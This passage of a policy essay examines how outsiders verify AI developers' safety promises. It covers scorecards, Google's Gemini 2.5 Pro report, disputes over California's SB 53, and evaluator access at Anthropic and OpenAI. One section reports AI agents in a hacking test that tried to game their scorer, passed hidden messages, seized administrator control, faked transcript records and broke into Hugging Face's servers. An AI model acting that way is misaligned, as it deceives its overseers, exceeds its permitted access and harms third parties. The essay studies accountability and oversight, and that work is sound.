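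The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging either 17 or 23 per cent, depending on the part of the paper. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analytics company. The text lists it among the companies with no points for weight security, but the detailed table gives it all three points. The error hardly affects the findings, but a company with a low score would gladly cite it.

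Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. Two people giving random answers at the same average rate would have agreed on about half. The team settled the other 117 by discussion, and blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying what that involved. Meta earned the point by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A scattered group of customers would probably agree less often than these two researchers, who had helped design the scoring.

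A missing point is also weak evidence of a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well without describing how. Some points were easy to earn, since companies whose models produce no images or sound automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound.

### The "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

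A dispute over a Google model shows what happens when people apply such wording to a particular event. In May 2024 Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved.

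Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published one because the release was "experimental", and that it had already run safety tests. According to TIME, Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a short report 22 days after the release and a longer one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

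The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that the late report broke the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It considered the other promise explicitly broken, because Google had not said whether governments were involved even when journalists asked. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's testers and the dates of their work.

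Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with three specialist firms (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. But the Institute received the model only after its public release.

On the wording alone, Google had a better case than its critics allowed. It had promised to report publicly without saying when, and "as appropriate" let it decide how much outside testing to consider. On the charge that PauseAI thought strongest, it could say by August that it had explained who was involved. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model, and most readers of the promise would surely have expected one by launch. Other companies found similar leeway in their own promises. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan,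 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

Nobody with authority settled whether Google had kept its promise. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that an MP had asked the British government in July for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest safety framework, but she did not say whether Google had complied.

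Google released its next major model, Gemini 3, that November. The launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, mentions early access for the Institute and names the same three firms. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes its outside testers only as "specialist independent groups", and the newsletter thezvi complained that readers couldn't verify who they were. In December, Google DeepMind and the Institute agreed to do more research together, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025).

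Google therefore did part of what the parliamentarians had asked. It might have done so without the letter, because it had worked with the Institute since 2023 and the parliamentarians could not threaten it with a penalty. The letter's clearest effect was probably to get an answer about when the Institute received the model.

### A test that a stranger could apply

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. The promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved could be rewritten along these lines:

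> By the end of the first day on which the public can use a new model, under any label, the company will publish a list of every outside organisation that tested it. The list will give the dates each organisation had access and the version it tested. Each organisation may publicly confirm or correct its own entry. If no outsider tested the model, the company will say so.

Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed this test on the evening of 25 March, and someone with no technical training and no inside access to Google could have checked this. Labelling the model "experimental" would not have changed the result. The launch post for Gemini 3 would also have fallen short, because it gives no dates and ends its list of testers with "and more". The testers' right to correct their entries is based on a suggestion from thezvi, who argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts a company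 gives about their work.

A same-day deadline might encourage a developer to rush its tests. A thirty-day deadline would be just as easy to check, although the public would learn less before using the model. A more serious weakness is that a developer could give a friendly tester access for one afternoon and truthfully list the tester. A stranger could check that the testing took place, but would need an expert to judge its quality.

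### When the promise has legal force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Within weeks the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the dispute depended on a sentence OpenAI had written itself.

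OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate models by how dangerous their abilities could be, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model's safety report, says that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards", though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project said that a High rating also required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, which OpenAI did not appear to have in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the requirement in the system card.

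This disagreement was partly about wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The disagreement was also about fact, because OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure how long a model could work alone and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for this kind of work.

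OpenAI may have meant its rule that way all along. But it published its explanation in the report that accompanied the release, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was honestly clarifying the rule or reinterpreting it to suit the release. Its reading would have been much easier to accept if it had clarified the rule a month earlier, before anything depended on the rule's meaning.

The Midas Project's next accusation was easier to check. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report from September 2026, describes a second framework that OpenAI published in May. Under it, OpenAI was to give each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project searched the reports on GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra for these levels and found none, and anyone can repeat the search. OpenAI denied breaking the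 law and said that its approach was still based on the older Preparedness Framework, while the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories. OpenAI might also argue that it promised to assign the levels but never promised to publish them, so even this promise could have been worded better.

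Neither accusation has led to a public ruling. In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. On 1 October he served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and on 16 November he sued. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants the company to give up profits from the practices he objects to, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face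 Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

Neither news report mentions SB 53 or the Midas Project. A court may now decide whether OpenAI misled the public about safety, but that would be because an attack damaged another company. Customers who had waited for an official answer about GPT-5.3-Codex would still not have one nine months later, and OpenAI had released several newer models by then.

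### Scorecards and trackers

OpenAI, which the Midas Project has repeatedly accused, had the highest score in the White House study. Google came third, on evidence collected up to three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company can keep 25 promises and break the twenty-sixth, so a high average is a poor guide to whether it has kept a particular promise, and a customer cannot tell from a score of 77 per cent whether to leave now.

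The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run from Stanford, rates developers on what they disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* credits Google with telling account holders about training on their data, but finds that it does not disclose the sources of the usage data it trains on. A buyer might reasonably choose another supplier because of this omission, but it would be unfair to call it a breach unless Google had promised to disclose those sources.

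The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, is closer to what a coalition needs. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that Watchtower tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Its entries therefore concern particular acts that others can look up. The drawback is that The Midas Project both makes the accusations and decides what counts as a violation.

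Some evidence suggests that scorecards are useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an index that has rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. The study, based on internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This finding does not show that customers would leave a company because of its score.

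### Nobody elected the judges

PauseAI, the Midas Project and four university researchers have no public mandate to decide whether a company has kept its word. Campaign groups also have their own aims and can choose whom to accuse. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI had published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. A boycott of Google alone could have sent business to companies that had behaved no better.

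The parliamentarians' signatures only partly answer this objection. The signatories came from more than ten parties and many had won elections, but others were peers and bishops. They all signed as individuals, and PauseAI UK had written the charge before they saw it.

If hundreds of customers routinely followed a private judge's verdicts, as Hadfield and Weingast's model requires, the judge would have real power over the developer and everyone who relies on its products. The judge could not fine anybody or close anything down, and customers would remain free to ignore it. That is a good defence of a judge with little influence, but it becomes weaker as more customers follow the verdicts.

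A more persuasive argument is that the company chose the rule. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 asks a developer for little more than to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. Someone who checks whether OpenAI published the risk levels its own framework describes is imposing very few of their own values on OpenAI. The argument is weaker when the promise uses a phrase like "as appropriate", because the judge has to supply most of the meaning. A precise promise therefore makes a private judge easier to justify, as well as making the verdict easier to agree on.

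Defenders can add that elected officials had an opportunity to give their own verdict. The British minister offered no assessment of Google, and Bonta's office would not discuss its plans. Their silence does not authorise anyone else to speak for the public, but it can mean that a private verdict is the only one available while the model is still in use.

A private judge could also borrow some of a court's safeguards. It could publish its test before a release, apply it to every company that had made the same promise, and give the accused company a week to answer. Campaigners could bring accusations and leave the decision to a panel chosen by the customers, staff and insurers who would have to act on it. The panel would then claim to represent only the people it was asking to make a sacrifice, rather than the public. But large customers would probably want several of the seats, and they are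 the group a developer has most reason to pay off.

According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis wants an official alternative, a Frontier AI Standards Body inside the US government. It would be similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would have a better claim to public authority than any panel of customers, and would come closer to the one recognised judge that Hadfield and Weingast have in mind. But the companies it judged, including the one Hassabis runs, would have only one body to lobby.

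Any of these judges would still depend on facts that the developer holds. The AI Security Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, and Google's critics learned this because Google told a journalist five months later.

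## How outsiders find out what happens inside a developer

Outsiders usually cannot order a developer to hand over documents. They can test the models it releases or listen to staff who decide to talk, though the developer can dismiss those staff. With the developer's permission and on its terms, they can also investigate an incident or send an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer for a sustained period with access to internal systems and staff.

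### Tests of released models

Anyone with an account can test whether a released model leaks private data or helps with a cyberattack. Other customers can repeat the test, so people are fairly likely to agree on the result. But the test cannot show whether the developer did the safety work it promised before release. Customers also cannot test models that the developer uses only internally. For example, about 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

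Testers who have no arrangement with the developer pay their own costs and can get into trouble for finding a flaw. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* warns that they lack legal protection and have no good system for reporting what they find. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer.

A developer can also invite outside testers to examine a model before release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate for launch. Testing the final candidate reduces the risk that a developer will show testers a weaker model than the one it sells. One of those testers was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal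 pilots, done under confidentiality agreements, that provided no meaningful oversight.

Payment also complicates outside testing. *Strengthening safety with external testing* sets out OpenAI's confidentiality and publication terms for testers. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives testers either funding or cheap computing, and the payment never depends on the result. A tester that wants to be hired again may still hesitate to embarrass its client. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

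Developers have gradually given evaluators more information. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with a draft internal review of that report. METR wrote in its own review that Anthropic also answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR learned much more than it could have from the published report, but it was still checking an argument that Anthropic had written.

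### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

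OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the data the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

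Some agents thought that Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, might hold clues about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made the site's server reveal unrelated data. By that afternoon the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them eventually took part. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

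Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and that realisation. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Signs of trouble had appeared earlier inside OpenAI. The company later told investigators that a model had first gained administrator control of the package store on 26 June, and several of its researchers said the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Neither fact shows that OpenAI knew at the time.

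Hugging Face could see the attack because its own servers were the target. In its forensic analysis, it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A developer that skips a promised safety test leaves no similar record on anyone else's machines. The attack is therefore a poor guide to how often outsiders would detect a developer quietly breaking a commitment, because the victim had its own records and a reason to call the police.

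The victim's records also could not fully explain the attack, because only OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning. The Decoder described the attack's goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, however, read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

### Six days at OpenAI

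On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI added one of the seven, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. They could therefore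 explain in great detail what the agents did, but could not say whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The extra visits clearly improved the report. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that was organising much of the others' work. They would probably have got this wrong if they had stopped after two days.

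They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. But they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data.

Wijk and colleagues checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Many transcripts had pieces missing, so they covered only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. Because this method checks one of the developer's records against another, it would expose careless omissions but might not expose a developer that had altered both. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

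The agents could also have introduced errors, because they had learned to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, all of them small and obvious tests. By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators thought the agents were unlikely to have deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out.

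Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.

METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted about $400,000 of free model use. It could probably have paid for that itself, since METR's *Updates* announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A smaller evaluator might have had to accept the free use or give up. Even if METR had paid, the investigators would still have needed OpenAI's help to process up to 400 million tokens a minute and to use the model with its cybersecurity filters turned off.

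OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the investigators' private report to the company. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The published report marks the important deletions, and its authors stand by their conclusions. But they say their judgement in drafting and editing it was affected by knowing that a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. Even an unpaid investigator has a reason to be lenient, because the next developer can refuse it access.

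OpenAI, which had worked with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike, published its own account on the same day, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outsiders' was 91. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents in the United States, by law if necessary. That is a fair standard for judging OpenAI's terms, but without the investigation, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked another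 company.

### How the terms changed in October

After the report, both companies promised to give evaluators longer access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out the evaluators' own minimum conditions, which were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

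The terms discussed in private were less generous. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. One of these people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed since then.

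Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the evaluators it already knew controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, the right to redact can give it almost as much control as the right to approve the report.

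METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. For studies of how an unreleased model behaves, it also asked for roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing that work would have.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters describes three tiers:

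- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
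- The top tier has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so it could in principle report that the company had broken a promise.

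Evaluators seem to have gained a lot in ten days. Amodei had already made his promise in public, so strict editorial control would have been embarrassing to defend, and Reuters' reporting that week may have added to the pressure. But METR was in an unusually strong position because it had its own money and a well-known report. SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report but still needs permission to publish its review of this one.

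Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Unlike METR, a bank's examiners are also backed by a regulator. Six people could probably still check one specific promise, such as a promise to run a particular test before a launch, if they knew to look for it.

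### What OpenAI offered in November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because both involve six people. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether anyone would notice. In the table, METR's terms come from Reuters and UA.News, and Apollo's come from its own announcement, as quoted by the magazine Mother Jones and by Zvi, who writes the newsletter thezvi.

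| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
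| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information, except on excluded subjects | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can question publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on using what staff say |

Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test. If Apollo finds no other evidence and OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but not that it concerned a skipped test.

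The other three agreements are narrower still or less clearly defined. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey, and they have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight weeks of wider access in early 2027.

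Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving customers much reason to trust what OpenAI says about them.

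### Whether OpenAI kept its September promise

Zvi and Mother Jones argue that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Zvi points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, said he had seen evaluators bargaining over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

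Zvi's most important objection here is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI skipped a promised test, an assessor would probably find out only by accident.

OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says longer embedded work will follow. It presents them as part of its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord, and Zvi notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who criticised METR's assignment as extremely narrow, considers the projects reasonable if they lead to better ones. The agreements give outsiders far more than they had a year earlier.

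But the critics are right about the wording of the pledge. A company would not normally choose which colleagues an employee studying the same subject could question. The dispute would have been easier to settle if Altman had said which employees he meant, since "employee-level access" could mean a receptionist's access or a chief scientist's. Anthropic at least named its risk assessment teams, so METR can compare its own access with theirs.

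### Why developers want secrecy

The companies fear that evaluators will carry their designs to rivals, which is understandable because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator could also leak something by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Reuters notes that technology companies routinely stop the firms they work with from passing on confidential information.

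Some of what the companies want to keep secret is also evidence about safety. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and Wijk and colleagues relied on this record to understand the Hugging Face attack. A new design might let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down, which would be a valuable trade secret but would make the next investigation harder. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR even in its top tier. METR could still notice that a finished model's written reasoning had become less informative, but perhaps too late to influence the design.

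Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for privileged access. Without common standards, a laboratory can use that access as leverage over what they report. It would help if evaluators could always say when a deletion had changed what readers could conclude, as METR and Apollo now can. A customer deciding whether to renew a contract needs to know that the evaluator found a problem it was not allowed to describe, but doesn't need to know how the model works.

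### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. Korbak had also been its main technical contact for the METR investigation.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. On 1 September The Information had reported that a new technique made the company's Astra model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Balesni says that investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see three researchers' conversations with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed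 them.

OpenAI says it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three dismissed researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They added that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but they did not describe the breach. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, and that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

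The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he believes the researchers lost their jobs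 for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has alleged a serious breach without saying what it was. OpenAI could have good grounds that it prefers to keep private, and a company will naturally investigate if it suspects a leak of its most valuable designs. METR would be an awkward judge of the dispute, because it has since hired Greenblatt.

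Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they can discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, because the remaining employees do not know which conversations were forbidden. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If this fear is common, evaluators would lose an important source of help. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's researchers helped the outsiders understand how the company had assembled its data, which outsiders need to know before they can ask for what is missing.

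### What protects staff who speak out

Employees can see things that no outside test would reveal, including whether their own team did the work it promised. They also risk the most by disclosing what they see. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies said in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns in public (reproduced in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*). Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* explains that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, refused to make that promise and gave up his equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had removed it from recent exit documents.

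The letter also identified a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal conduct. California's SB 53 has probably narrowed this gap, because an employee who reports that a large developer ignored its own safety framework may now be reporting a breach of the law. Someone who reports a danger that the framework does not mention is in a weaker position. Protection for reporting illegal conduct also may not extend to an informal conversation with a private evaluator.

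The three researchers wrote a letter, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, urging OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A clear rule would let OpenAI punish real leaks without frightening other employees, and it would require little of the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

The private interviews that METR proposed would also help if the developer could not work out who said what. Apollo's terms make it difficult to keep sources anonymous. If an employee tells Apollo about a broken promise and Apollo has no other evidence, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. OpenAI will have chosen the people Apollo interviewed, so it may easily guess which of them talked.

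## What staff, customers, investors, insurers and local communities can withhold

An employee who learns that a developer has broken a promise can stop working there, as well as telling an evaluator. Customers, investors, insurers and the towns that host data centres can each withhold something too. How much a refusal harms the developer depends on what it loses, how soon it can find a replacement, and how many people have to act together. Whether anyone actually refuses depends on what they would lose by doing so. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes some of this easier to estimate, because the company had to publish figures that developers usually keep private.

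### Staff who threaten to leave

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Hardly any employees had to resign to achieve this. The episode shows how strong a staff threat can be, but it doesn't show that staff would use one to enforce a safety promise, because here they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to supervise the company.

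The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed of AI development, contained no threat. It probably differed from the 2023 OpenAI staff letter more because of the signatories' circumstances than because of how strongly they felt. In 2023 Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, so they had jobs to go to if they left. Many also owned shares whose value looked safer with Altman in charge. The board could meet their demands in an evening, and anyone could see whether it had. Nine in ten of their colleagues had signed, so nobody needed to fear leaving alone.

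A demand to slow down has none of these advantages. Slower development could reduce the value of the staff's shares, and an engineer who quit in protest would struggle to find a frontier developer that moves more slowly. A company may also refuse to slow down alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the industry to join any slowdown.

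Staff who demanded that their employer finish a promised outside test would be in a better position, because the company could meet that demand on its own and a rival would gladly hire anyone who left. The staff would still be asking for a delay that might cost them money.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and had earned about $35 billion in the previous year, or $6.6 million per employee. This average greatly overstates the revenue lost when one employee leaves, just as the average merchant's trade overstated what a medieval city lost when one merchant left. Customers would keep paying if fifty salespeople resigned, but the company might lose months if the fifty people who knew how to run its largest training jobs resigned together. A small group can therefore have a lot of power if few others can do its work, although the developer can also identify its members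 and pay them more.

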